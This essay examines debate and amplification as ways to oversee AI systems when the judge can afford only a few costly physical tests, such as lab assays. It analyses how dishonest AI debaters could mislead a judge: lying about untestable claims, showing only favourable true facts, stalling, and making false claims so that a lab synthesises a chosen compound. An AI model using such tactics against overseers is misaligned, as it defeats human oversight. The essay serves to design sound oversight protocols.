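# Physical experiments as costly judge queries in debate and amplification

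## What it means for a judge to pay for a test

Debate and amplification are two methods for supervising an AI system on work that its supervisor cannot check directly. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both in 2018, and the field around them is called scalable oversight. In most of its theory, the supervisor is a person who reads arguments and decides which to believe. But to learn whether a molecule slows a disease, or whether a program finishes within an hour, the supervisor may have to pay for a test, such as a laboratory experiment, a measurement or a run of code. Tests take money and time, so there will usually be far fewer of them than claims to check. The AI systems making those claims also may not be honest.

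### Debate and amplification

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two AI systems, the debaters, with a human judge. Both debaters see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which of them was more truthful and useful. The game is zero-sum, and a model is trained by playing it many times against a copy of itself.

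Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't need to think of either point, because each debater had a reason to bring up whatever hurt the other's case. Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say is an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) add in *How to Avoid Debate* that the two systems must be equally able and that one of them must be telling the truth. They study what a judge can do with a single system, best described as a claimant, and no opponent.

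Amplification has no opponent either. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a person splits a question too hard to answer alone into subquestions, copies of the current AI model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains to predict the team's combined answer, which makes it a better helper in the next round. At the start, the model answers at random and the person does all the work. Christiano and colleagues tried the scheme on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written algorithm standing in for the person. The model learned from tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions.

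Debate and amplification are closely related. Irving and colleagues came across debate while trying to understand amplification, and they expect the two to have similar power in theory. An important difference when tests are scarce is that a debater gains by pointing at the weakest part of the other side's case, whereas nobody in plain amplification has that incentive. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, counts debate among the most promising candidates for overseeing advanced systems, but considers every existing version insufficient in at least some way.

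### Missing computation and missing information

A judge can fail to settle a claim for two quite different reasons, and only one of them calls for a test.

Sometimes the judge has all the information needed to work out the answer and lacks only the time or skill. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to a very large limit. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks. For a limit of 2^60 (about a billion billion), this takes roughly 60 rounds. The definition of a prime determines the answer, so the debaters only need to supply the computation the judge lacks.

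Suppose the question is whether a hidden coin shows heads or tails. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate this if the coin stays hidden. However long and intelligently the debaters argue, the judge will be no better off. The judge lacks information about the world, and somebody has to look at the coin to get it. The passport example is partly like this too, because the judge must either take the two-week figure on trust or call the passport office.

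In an intermediate case, the debaters have the information and the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues built their first experiment on this case because they had no AI systems that could outthink a human judge, and it was easier to give the debaters more information than the judge. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With randomly chosen pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images. But the rules made it impossible to lie about a pixel. A debater can lie about a laboratory result, and the judge can find out whether the report is accurate only by checking the result directly.

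Evidence from debates between language models fits this distinction. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate did well in experiments where the judge could not see the passage under discussion, and that the advantage shrank when the judge could see it. They infer that some of the gain came from debaters fetching evidence rather than helping the judge reason.

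AI has recently made the computational half of the problem much easier. In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) had AI agents answer four scientific questions with arguments written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. The longest argument ran to 428 lines, but the human reviewer never had to read more than 97 lines of assumptions and conclusions. The checker establishes only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. For one question, which was to estimate the number of fish in a lake, the agents could request simulated observations, because the number can't be derived without data about the lake.

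Many claims in drug development are of this kind. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. The company reported that patients taking 60 mg a day in a mid-stage trial gained an average of 98.4 mL of lung capacity over 12 weeks (Insilico Medicine, 2026). It then began a Phase III trial. A better argument about the drug's molecular target would not have replaced the mid-stage trial.

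### Oracles, queries and budgets

The theory of debate represents the judge's outside source of answers as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Each use of the oracle is a query. In most of this literature, the oracle stands for human judgment. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) say in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that all earlier theoretical work on debate models human judgment this way.

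*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines the oracle as any function from a string of bits to a single bit. The oracle can represent human judgment, search results, camera and sensor observations, or the outputs of API calls (requests that one program sends to another). The paper's main results do not require knowing how the oracle arrives at its answers. A theorem about a human rater therefore also applies to a laboratory assay, provided that the assay behaves as the theorem requires.

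The definitions already show two differences between a physical test and a human judgment. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the formal analyses treat human judgments as defining what is correct. If the goal is a contract that a careful lawyer would approve, the lawyer's approval can't really be mistaken. An assay only provides evidence about whether a compound binds to a protein, and that evidence can be wrong.

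The other difference is how well we can expect debaters to predict the oracle's answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let debaters query the oracle freely and count only the judge's queries. They reason that a debater's "query" is a prediction of what a human would say, and that a model trained on a great deal of human writing should be good at such predictions. It is much less clear that a model can predict the outcome of an experiment nobody has run.

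The budget is the number of queries the judge can afford. Irving and colleagues tried out a very small one in a game for human players: two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge doesn't, and each debater may reveal one pixel during the whole debate. A debater can say anything about the picture, but an opponent who knows that a stated colour is false can spend the one pixel on proving it. In informal play, lying turned out to be extremely difficult. (Not everyone counts the same thing. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how many bits of the debate transcript the judge must read. A judge who reads a thousand words and runs one assay has used up one test.)

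Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, the judge needs only a constant number of queries, meaning one that doesn't grow with the length of the work under dispute. In theory, this is about as strong as a bound can be. In practice, the size of the constant also matters, because a judge with money for five tests could afford three queries but not three thousand.

Two guarantees describe how well a protocol works. Completeness means that an honest party defending a true answer wins with at least a stated probability, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that the judge accepts a false answer with at most a stated probability, whatever the dishonest party does. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two ideas for a single claimant. In a debate, soundness depends on having an honest opponent. Certifying a conclusion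 means accepting it under a protocol whose soundness bound is known.

The exact probabilities hardly matter in theory papers, because the judge can repeat the whole protocol and take the majority outcome, but they matter a lot when the judge can run only a few tests. Suppose each run uses one test, the runs are independent, and the judge reaches the wrong verdict in one run out of three. A majority vote over five runs reduces the error only to 21%. If an honest party never loses, however, the judge can reject an answer after its defender loses once. A false answer that survives each run with probability one third then survives the same five runs with probability 1/243, or about 0.4%.

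### A debate that ends with a test

Brown-Cohen and colleagues opened their presentation at ICML 2024, a large machine-learning conference, with an invented debate that illustrates the use of a test. One debater says it could reverse the hash function that Bitcoin relies on, which is designed to be easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The other calls this a lie. The first describes its method in impressive-sounding nonsense about "quantum primes", and the second objects that the method would fail too often to be useful. At this point, a judge without a background in cryptography cannot tell who is right.

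The second debater then predicts that the algorithm will either fail to run within an hour or fail on at least one input from an attached list. Anyone can check this prediction. The first debater hands over its code, which doesn't work, so the second debater wins. The judge never had to understand the method, because the debate turned a vague claim into one that a single run could refute.

Sam Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a similar rule for debates in practice: debaters should back their factual claims with evidence, such as a scientific paper or code that the judge can run.

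The Bitcoin example has three advantages for the judge that laboratory work lacks. Running the code supplies missing computation, which a patient enough person could do by tracing the program by hand. It also takes few resources, and a second run would normally give the same result.

### Ninety-nine assays and money for five

Li and colleagues explain their protocol with a claim that counts as true if a majority of 99 published papers support it. In a version with physical tests, laboratory assays replace the papers. An AI system claims that a drug candidate works, and all parties agree beforehand that the claim counts as true if at least 50 of 99 assay results are positive. The system provides a table of the 99 results. The judge has 5,000 dollars and can have a laboratory repeat any assay for 1,000 dollars. Repeating all of them would cost 99,000 dollars.

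Splitting the claim into 99 smaller ones is a decomposition, and each of the 99 is a leaf claim, which a single test settles. The majority rule is not one of them. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify that the rule fits the question. For a real drug, that would take a serious argument of its own, because a compound can do well in 50 assays and still be useless in patients. The example takes the rule as given and is only about the table.

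Five repeats cover about a twentieth of the table. Whether the judge needs more depends on how many entries would have to be false for the conclusion to be false. That number is one if the table shows 50 positives and seventeen if it shows 66.

Because of noise, a repeat can come out negative even if the original result was honestly reported. A judge with four tests left may not have enough to determine whether noise or a dishonest report explains the failure.

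So far the judge may repeat any assay on the list, but whoever drew up the list and whoever supplies the compound have some control over what can be tested. Some assays may also need a cell line or an instrument that only the drug's developer owns. A dishonest party with influence over any of this would put its false entries among the results the judge cannot check.

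## When the parties choose which fact is tested

A judge who can run only one test has to choose which fact to check, and usually knows less than the parties about which is worth testing. A claimant knows which of its results are strong, and an opponent may know which are false. If they influence the choice, the test may become more informative, or they may steer it away from facts that would hurt their case. A model from AI safety and another from economics can be used to work out which happens.

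### Feature debate

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) includes an experiment in its definition of a debate. Both debaters know the true state of the world, but the judge doesn't. After they argue, the judge runs a single experiment, and the result helps decide the winner. The experiment narrows down the possibilities but may not settle the question. For example, comparing two menus is an easy but not very reliable way to find out which restaurant you would prefer.

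The environment determines which experiments are available, and the designer of a debate generally can't change them. The designer can choose the rule for selecting an experiment, and that rule can depend on everything the debaters have said. The judge might test whatever a debater disputes, or whatever a debater nominates. No selection rule helps with a claim that no available experiment can test.

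Most of Kovařík and Carey's results concern a simple case they call feature debate. The world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question is about a quantity that depends on them. In a laboratory, each feature could be one measurement. Each argument a debater makes must state the value of one feature. The judge can verify any feature, but only one per debate.

Kovařík and Carey then leave lies out of the analysis because, as in Irving and colleagues' one-pixel game, the opponent can direct the judge's test at any lie. Telling ten lies is no better for a debater than telling one, since a single disproved statement is enough to lose. If the threat of a test deters lying, the judge may never need to run it.

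They offer this as a reason for simplifying the model and don't prove a theorem about it. For a test to deter lying, the opponent has to recognise the lie, the feature has to be testable and the result has to be reliable. The penalty also has to leave the debater worse off than telling the truth would. Payoffs in the model run from −1 to 1. Suppose that a debater stuck with the wrong answer will get −1 if it tells the truth, and that a lie will win unless the judge exposes it. Exposure can't leave this debater with less than −1, so it should lie if there is any chance of getting away with it. A debater who is free to switch to the true answer can secure at least a draw, worth 0, so it gains from lying only if the chance of exposure is below one half.

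The threat also depends on debaters caring about a test only for what it reveals. Kovařík and Carey define, but don't analyse, an extension to dangerous experiments, which sometimes return information and sometimes bypass the debate and directly set both debaters' payoffs and the size of the error. For example, a debater that wants a laboratory to synthesise a particular compound could make a false claim about it so that the judge will test it. The debater would lose the argument, but the compound would exist. This suggests that where a test can do harm, the judge needs to restrict the set of experiments before the debate starts.

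### True facts that mislead

Even when debaters cannot lie, they can choose which true facts the judge hears. The judge in feature debate updates correctly on each fact but ignores that an interested party selected it. The judge stops after each debater has stated N facts.

If the answer depends on at most N features, truth wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With N + 1 features, truth is no longer guaranteed to win. Kovařík and Carey construct questions for which the judge's worst-case error is then as large as possible, and others for which the average error is 1/2.

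Suppose 66 of the 99 assays are truly positive, so the claim that at least 50 are positive is true. The judge starts out thinking that each assay is equally likely to be positive or negative, and can hear ten results from each debater. One debater shows ten positives and the other shows ten negatives. All twenty results are accurate, so the judge's one test doesn't help, and the judge still gives the claim a probability of 1/2. If the judge had picked twenty results at random, about thirteen would have been positive. If each debater could show fifty results, the first would show fifty positives, which would prove the claim.

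Some questions are harder for one side than for the other. If a drug works only when every condition on a long list holds, the debater defending it must show that they all hold, while the opponent can talk about something else. If the drug does work but the judge initially considers each condition very unlikely, the judge will be almost certain of the wrong answer when even one condition has not been shown.

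A debater can also stall. Kovařík and Carey's example uses a true fact that looks fatal to the other side's case, and a second true fact, just as unlikely beforehand, that cancels it. In a laboratory dispute, the first might be that the controls on one plate were contaminated, and the second that somebody repeated the plate with clean controls. The honest debater has to spend a turn on the reply, or several turns if the reply takes several facts. (In an experiment with language models, *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* found that a few fact checks left the judge worse off on average than none.)

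Debate looks more promising when each fact is independent evidence, as in a list of pros and cons. Each fact then multiplies the odds by some factor, whatever else the judge has heard, and both debaters do best by showing their strongest facts first. Suppose a compound starts with even odds of working. Three results favour it, multiplying the odds by 8, 4 and 2, and two count against it, dividing the odds by 4 and 2, so the correct odds are 8 to 1 in favour. The judge's odds are 2 to 1 after one round, 4 to 1 after two and 8 to 1 after three.

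But independence doesn't protect a judge who stops early. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, one result multiplies the odds by 16, and ten weak results each halve them. The correct odds are 1 to 64, but after one round the judge believes 8 to 1. The side with the single strong result wins if the judge stops before the fourth round. Independence does help the judge see how far the odds could still move. If debaters show their strongest evidence first, no later fact from a side can be stronger than the one it just showed. A judge who knows that the side with the weak results has nine left can work out that they might bring the odds down from 8 to 1 to as little as 1 to 64.

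Kovařík and Carey prove another bound for a judge who learns one binary digit of one measurement at a time. Suppose the first measurement can move the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4 and so on, with smaller changes in a measurement having proportionally smaller maximum effects. Their proof then limits the error to about 0.19 after ten rounds and 0.035 after 28. The formula in their stated result gives slightly smaller numbers, which the proof doesn't support for short debates. The bound requires the judge to know beforehand which measurements matter most.

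They also suggest a check that uses no tests. If the outcome depends heavily on which debater speaks last, the debate is probably far from the truth. But a debate can also be far from the truth when the order doesn't matter. In the example with ten results each, the order makes no difference, and the judge still misses the right answer.

### One claimant, two values, one test

In feature debate, the judge sees whatever the parties choose to show. A judge who understands their incentives can do better by committing to a rule beforehand, and economists have calculated how much better. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein study a single claimant (the "speaker") and a judge (the "listener") who can check one of two facts. Their example is an employer who has time to interview only one of a worker's two previous employers. The claimant knows both facts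 and always wants the judge to accept.

In their main example, the two facts are numbers x and y between 0 and 1, and all pairs are equally likely. They could be two scores for a compound. The claim is that x + y is at least 1. On a square with x along one side and y along the other, the claim is true above a diagonal and false below it, and the area of any region is the probability that the pair falls in it.

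Without a test, the claimant says the same thing whether the claim is true or false, so the judge learns nothing. The judge would be wrong half the time by either accepting every claim or rejecting every claim.

Now suppose the judge always tests x and accepts the claim if x is at least a threshold t. The judge accepts a false claim when x is at least t and y is less than 1 − x. These cases form a triangle of area (1 − t)²/2. The judge rejects a true claim when x is below t and y is at least 1 − x, and these cases form a triangle of area t²/2. The total error is smallest at t = 1/2, where each triangle has area 1/8 and the total is 1/4.

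Suppose instead that the claimant chooses which score the judge tests, and that this score must reach a threshold z of at least 1/2. The claimant will choose the higher score. The judge then accepts false claims in two triangles, one for each score, with a total area of (1 − z)². The judge rejects true claims when both scores are below z but add up to at least 1, which is a triangle with area (2z − 1)²/2. The total error is smallest at z = 2/3, where it equals 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6. This agrees with Glazer and Rubinstein's figures, and the table breaks down the errors.

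| Rule | False claim accepted | True claim rejected | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, accept everything | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Test x, threshold 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Claimant picks the score, threshold 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Claimant picks the score, threshold 2/3 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 1/6 |
| Claimant states both scores, judge tests one at random | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The third row is the one I would expect a real judge to fall into.

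Letting the claimant choose the test helps the judge only if the threshold also rises to account for that choice.

Even the best rule only lowers the share of false claims that get through from 25%, when the judge always tests x, to 22%. It helps honest claimants more, cutting their rate of wrongful rejection from 25% to 11%. These rates are averages over all the compounds that might turn up. The claim is false for a compound with scores of 0.9 and 0.05, yet that compound gets through every time, so the rule offers no soundness guarantee against a party who can choose which compound to submit.

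No rule can bring the error below 1/6. Suppose three compounds have scores of (0.6, 0.6), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6). Only the first satisfies the claim, but a party can report "0.6 and 0.6" for any of them. If the judge responds to that report by testing the first score, the second compound can be wrongly accepted. If the judge tests the second score, the third compound can be. If the judge rejects without testing, the first compound is wrongly rejected. Under any rule, the three error probabilities add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein show that non-overlapping triples like this fill half the area of the square. The average error in that half is at least 1/3, so the overall error is at least 1/6.

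Random testing does no better than a fixed test here, but it helps with other claims. Suppose a claim is true if at least two of three assays are positive, each assay is as likely to be positive as negative, and the judge can repeat one. Under the best rule, the claimant names two assays as positive, and the judge tosses a coin to choose which of them to repeat. True claims always pass. A false claim passes half the time if one assay is positive and never if none are, so the total error is 3/16, or about 19%. Without the coin toss, the lowest possible error is 25%.

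With two facts to choose from and one accurate test, the judge's optimal rule has an error of at most 1/3, whatever the claim. Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that, for problems with finitely many possibilities, the judge doesn't have to be bound to the optimal rule, because there is an equilibrium in which following it is still the judge's best option after hearing the claimant.

Later work supports letting the claimant help choose which fact is tested. *Information transmission in persuasion models* (2024) describes a firm that asks a worker to pick one of several evaluation tracks, including one aimed at people with better technical skills, and shows that offering this choice can raise the firm's expected payoff.

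### What a debater's choice gives away

Glazer and Rubinstein had earlier studied how a judge should interpret two debaters' choice of evidence. In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), each of five facts is equally likely to favour either side, and the side favoured by at least three should win. The judge can take in only two facts. Debaters can't lie, and they show only facts that favour them.

There are 32 possible combinations of facts. If one debater presents both facts, the best rule gives the wrong verdict in four of them. If each debater presents one fact at the same time, the expected number is five. If one debater goes first and the other replies, it falls to three, using this rule:

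| First debater shows | Second debater wins by replying with |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

The rule lets the judge learn about a fact that nobody presented, though it looks arbitrary because all five facts carry the same weight. If the first debater shows fact 1 and the second replies with fact 3, the second presumably doesn't have fact 2, which would have won. That leaves four possible combinations of facts 4 and 5, and the first debater deserves to win in three of them.

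People seem to do something similar without working it out. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine a dispute over which of two television channels was better. The opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the students could answer with the report on Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% thought Wednesday's was more persuasive. *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* describes another scenario, in which one friend praises the musician at the far left of a band. About 66% of students preferred to criticise the musician next to that one rather than someone further along.

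A rule like the one in the table would be awkward to explain. When Glazer and Rubinstein allowed only rules based on one natural division of the facts into two groups, the best debate with a reply gave seven wrong verdicts. Requiring a single speaker to show two facts from the same group gave only four. Adding an opponent doesn't always help, at least when the rules have to be simple.

Fishman and Hagerty proposed a simpler scheme for a speaker who can show only one of many results. The judge puts the results in order beforehand. If the speaker shows the fourth, the judge assumes the first three were unfavourable. A laboratory could do this by fixing the order of its assays before running them. The claimant could still choose which result to present, but skipping earlier ones would count against it.

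All of this assumes that debaters can only present facts. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that if debaters can make broader claims, two moves are enough to eliminate mistakes. The first debater lists three facts that it says are in its favour, and the second wins only by proving that one of them isn't. For the 99 assays, the claimant would list fifty positives, the opponent would pick one, and the judge would repeat that assay. This takes one test instead of fifty, provided the opponent knows which entry is false and the repeat gives the right result. Kovařík and Carey also think that one of the most promising additions to their own model would be to allow high-level claims, which an opponent can later show to be false.

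### When one random test reveals everything

A judge can sometimes learn two values by testing only one of them. In *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, Carroll and Egorov (2019) give the example of a firm hiring a programmer. The firm wants to know a candidate's skill at mathematics, x, and at coding, y, but can test only one. The candidate wants the firm's estimate of x + y to be as high as possible.

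The firm asks the candidate to report a number, p, which should equal x/(x + y). It then tests mathematics with probability p and coding otherwise. If x is 0.6 and y is 0.3, an honest candidate reports 2/3. A mathematics test reveals that x is 0.6, and since a report of 2/3 means that x is twice y, the firm infers that y is 0.3. A coding test would instead reveal that y is 0.3, and the firm would infer that x is 0.6.

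A candidate who exaggerates the weaker skill gains nothing on average. Suppose the candidate reports 1/2, implying that the skills are equal. The firm then estimates a total of 1.2 after a mathematics test and 0.6 after a coding test. Each test happens half the time, so the average estimate is 0.9, the true total. In general, for a false report q, the expected estimate is q × (x/q) + (1 − q) × (y/(1 − q)), which equals x + y.

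This scheme is consistent with Glazer and Rubinstein's proof that a judge with one test must be wrong at least 1/6 of the time, because the claimants are rewarded differently. Carroll and Egorov's candidate is paid in proportion to the firm's estimate, while Glazer and Rubinstein's claimant gets nothing unless the total reaches 1. Under that rule, the candidate with a true total of 0.9 would get nothing for honesty, but could be accepted half the time by reporting 1/2. A judge can therefore use the scheme as it stands if they can scale a reward to the estimate, but not if they have to give a yes-or-no verdict.

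Carroll and Egorov work out exactly when full learning is possible. With two values, the payoff for appearing good at both must not exceed the sum of the payoffs for appearing good at each alone. This condition holds when the values are substitutes, and fails when each is worth little without the other. In the extreme case, the payoff depends only on the lower value. The judge would then have to test the first value every time to deter somebody whose first value is bad from claiming that both are good. For the same reason, the judge would have to test the second value every time, and can't do both.

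Drug development often looks more like the second case. A compound that works but is toxic may be worth nothing, and so may a harmless compound that doesn't work. If a developer is paid only for compounds that are both safe and effective, one test can't keep the developer honest about both properties, however the judge randomises. Rewarding each property separately would fix the incentive, but it would mean paying for compounds that nobody can use.

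The scheme also requires that the claimant know both values and that the test measure them on a meaningful scale. The judge doesn't need to know how common good candidates are, and the scheme still works if the claimant dislikes risk. Some versions rely on treating anyone caught in a false report as having the lowest possible value on everything, which would be harsh on someone who made an honest mistake.

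Whether cheaper tests help in these models depends on who does the testing. In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025), each member of a large audience decides whether to pay for a check, and cheaper checking leads the sender to release less informative evidence to the public.

### Claims that nobody can test

So far the judge could have tested either value, though the budget allowed only one test. If only x is testable in the two-score example, perhaps because measuring y requires a cell line that the claimant won't share, the best possible error rises from 1/6 to 1/4. The judge still runs one test, but can no longer let the claimant choose which score is tested.

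The judge still has to decide what to do with the claimant's statement about y. A judge who ignores it treats y as average and accepts the claim when x is at least 1/2. This produces the error of 1/4, split equally between false claims that pass and true claims that fail. Honest claimants lose when x is below 1/2 but y is high enough to make the claim true, and dishonest claimants win when x is at least 1/2 but y is low enough to make it false.

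Counting the statement as false, so that y contributes nothing, is much harsher. Since x alone almost never reaches 1, the judge rejects almost every claim and is wrong half the time, always against honest claimants. Accepting the statement on trust is just as inaccurate, because every claimant will say that y is 1 and every claim will pass. Those errors harm whoever relies on the verdict. Both results are this extreme because the two scores have equal weight. If y counted for less, being unable to test it would do less damage.

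Judges can also trust untested claims without anyone choosing that they should. Elasky and colleagues examined why language-model judges accepted wrong solutions to programming problems. For two of the pairings they studied, 92–100% of the wrong acceptances involved shortcuts, most often a judge restating a debater's claim as though that verified it. Those judges were supposed to be checking the work, so a rule against trusting untested claims may be hard to enforce.

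An opponent doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Glazer and Rubinstein cite work by Lipman and Seppi on equilibria in which the judge believes one party unless the other refutes it, and in which even a little hard evidence helps the judge a lot. But if no evidence can refute a claim, believing it until somebody refutes it is the same as trusting it, so a debater has reason to lie in claims of that kind. If the judge instead counts untestable claims as false, an opponent that controls the cell line can defeat a true claim by refusing to share the cells.

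When a claim can't be tested, a judge can reasonably ask who could have made it testable. The judge could count the claim as false if the party making it withholds the material needed to test it, and ignore the claim if nobody has the means to run the test. This resembles Fishman and Hagerty's treatment of skipped results and has a similar weakness, since a party may have an honest reason for withholding something, such as patient confidentiality.

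Another option, described in *Truthful AI*, is to treat overconfident statements as negligent when evaluators can't settle the question, while allowing suitably cautious ones. This would spare an honest party who admits to being unsure, but penalise one who speaks confidently because of good private evidence. A dishonest party could avoid the penalty by learning to hedge.

Sometimes the parties can replace an untestable claim with smaller claims that the judge can test. *The limits of AI safety via debate* warns that this may not always be possible, especially when time is short. For example, if y is a compound's effect over ten years, a laboratory can measure how quickly the compound breaks down this month, but the inference from that rate to the ten-year effect remains untested.

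## Testing only the step the debaters dispute

Splitting a claim into testable parts usually produces more parts than the judge has the budget to test. One test was enough in the assay dispute, where a debater listed fifty positives and an opponent picked one to repeat, but those positives were separate facts. In most scientific arguments, one result decides which experiment comes next, calculations combine the results, and an early mistake can invalidate everything after it. A single test can still settle such an argument, however long, if both debaters already know what every test would show.

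### Naming one line

The method is cross-examination, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit to 2020 work by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. One debater writes out all the work behind its answer, including a predicted result for every test. The opponent names one line it says is wrong. The judge checks only that line, and whoever is right about it wins the debate.

With the 99 assays, the debater defending the drug would write a result for each assay, followed by the number of positives so far. A last line would compare the total with 50, making 199 lines in all. If the opponent disputes an assay result, the judge runs that assay. If the opponent disputes a running total or the last line, the judge only has to check simple arithmetic. This is why *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same protocol, says the judge needs at most one query.

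The judge checks a line only against the lines it depends on, and assumes those are correct. Suppose a debater keeps a running total of positive assays and falsely reports assay 37 as positive. Every total from there on is one too high, but each still follows from the lines before it. The opponent therefore has to dispute the result for assay 37, because it would lose if it disputed the total after assay 60, even though that total is also wrong.

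If the final answer is wrong, at least one line doesn't follow correctly from the lines it depends on. If every line did, we could work down from the top and find each one true, including the last. If the work is entirely correct, the debater wins whichever line the opponent names.

An agreed procedure can also branch, for example by calling for a high-dose toxicity test if assay 1 is positive and a low-dose test if it is negative. The debater writes results only for the branch it says the procedure would take. If the debater lied about assay 1, every later result may be accurate but belong to the wrong branch, so the opponent has to name assay 1 as the disputed step.

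Brown-Cohen and colleagues' full definition of cross-examination also lets the judge and the debaters question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. With a language model, a copy can be the same model with the earlier messages removed. A lying debater then has to stay consistent with its copies without knowing what they have said. The protocol above assumes that tests are perfectly reliable, so it doesn't need the copies. They become useful when test results are random.

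### What the debaters and the judge pay

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove three theorems about tests that always give the same answer to the same question. In the table, T is the number of steps in the work, with each test counting as one step. S is the memory the work requires, and l is the length of a test's description. The table omits constant factors.

| Protocol | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Tests |
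|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated halving, agreed procedure | T log T | S log T | At most 1 |
| Cross-examination, agreed procedure | T log T | l log T | At most 1 |
| Cross-examination, debater also proposes the solution | T | l log T | At most 1 |

(The theorems give the number of tests only as a constant, but the protocols behind them never use more than one. The missing logarithm in the last row looks like a simplification, since the debaters follow the same protocol as in the row above.)

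Repeated halving works like the prime-counting debate, except that at each halfway point the debater describes exactly where the work stands instead of giving a count. The judge must read the full description in every round, which is a lot of reading if the work involves a lot of data. Cross-examination avoids this because the judge reads only the disputed line and the lines it depends on.

The last row covers questions where nobody has told the debaters how to find the answer. A debater could propose a compound and argue that it meets a specification. The parties need to agree only on how to check such arguments.

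In all three cases the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A judge with money for five assays could therefore settle five such debates of any length with no chance of error.

The opponent is essential when a calculation depends on experiments. Some of the best-known theorems in computer science show how a judge can verify an enormous calculation by questioning only the party that did it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that these theorems are false when the calculation includes calls to a black box, such as a laboratory test. Cross-examination by an opponent still works because nobody needs to look inside the test.

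The figure of one test is for a single debate, which matters more for experiments than for human opinions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend these debates mainly for training, and if every debate ended in a 1,000-dollar assay, ten thousand debates would cost 10 million dollars. After training, they would keep running the debates but trust the debater's answer, without consulting a human, unless the opponent pointed out a flaw. A laboratory could likewise run tests only when an opponent objects.

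### Twenty-three bits, at most two of them from the world

Even a judge who runs only one test must read enough to know which test to run. *Debate is efficient with your time*, published in February 2026, measures this amount of reading as debate query complexity. This is the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the debaters' messages and the input together, to be sure of the right verdict when one debater is honest. In a laboratory dispute, the input would be the facts that tests can reveal.

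The work takes the form of a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. The main bound is that the judge needs to read at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates.

Suppose one debater writes down the output of every gate in a circuit with a million gates, and the opponent names one gate. Naming it takes 20 bits, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. The judge reads those 20 bits, 1 bit for the output the debater claimed for that gate, and 2 bits for the gate's inputs, for a total of 23 bits. The judge knows what kind of gate it is, so they can check whether the output fits the inputs.

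The gate's inputs may be the outputs of other gates, which the judge reads from the debater's message, or facts about the world, which the judge has to test. So at most two of the 23 bits require a test, and for most gates in a large calculation, probably none do.

The judge can reduce the two tests to one by making the debater also write down a value for every fact about the world that the gates use, as in the 99-assay example. A million gates with two inputs each can combine at most a million and one separate facts into one answer, so the debater writes at most about two million lines. Naming one of them takes 21 bits, one more than before. The judge then runs one test if the dispute is over a fact and none if it is over a gate.

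Another protocol in the same paper, suited to claims made up of "and" and "or", always ends with the judge checking a single fact. Suppose a compound deserves a trial only if it is safe and effective, and it counts as effective if it succeeds in either of two assays. The debater who opposes the trial must choose which requirement to dispute, and chooses effectiveness. The debater who supports the trial must then choose an assay that they claim succeeds, and chooses the second. The judge runs that assay. The judge reads one more bit than the number of levels in the claim, which here makes three bits.

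If the answer can depend on any of n facts, the judge must read at least log n bits, because each bit gives a choice between only two places to look next. A judge who reads six bits can end up looking in at most 63 different places, too few to cover 99 assays. Seven bits allow 127. Choosing at random where to look saves at most about three bits if the judge may be wrong no more than a third of the time.

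Nearly all of those bits can come from the debaters' messages, so this isn't a bound on tests.

*Debate is efficient with your time* also shows that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every question that debate can decide efficiently. These questions form the class PSPACE/poly, which roughly means that a computer could answer them with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly only after an extremely long time. An ordinary debate on such a question may leave the judge with a long calculation at the end. In the proof, one debater writes out that calculation and the other names a gate in it.

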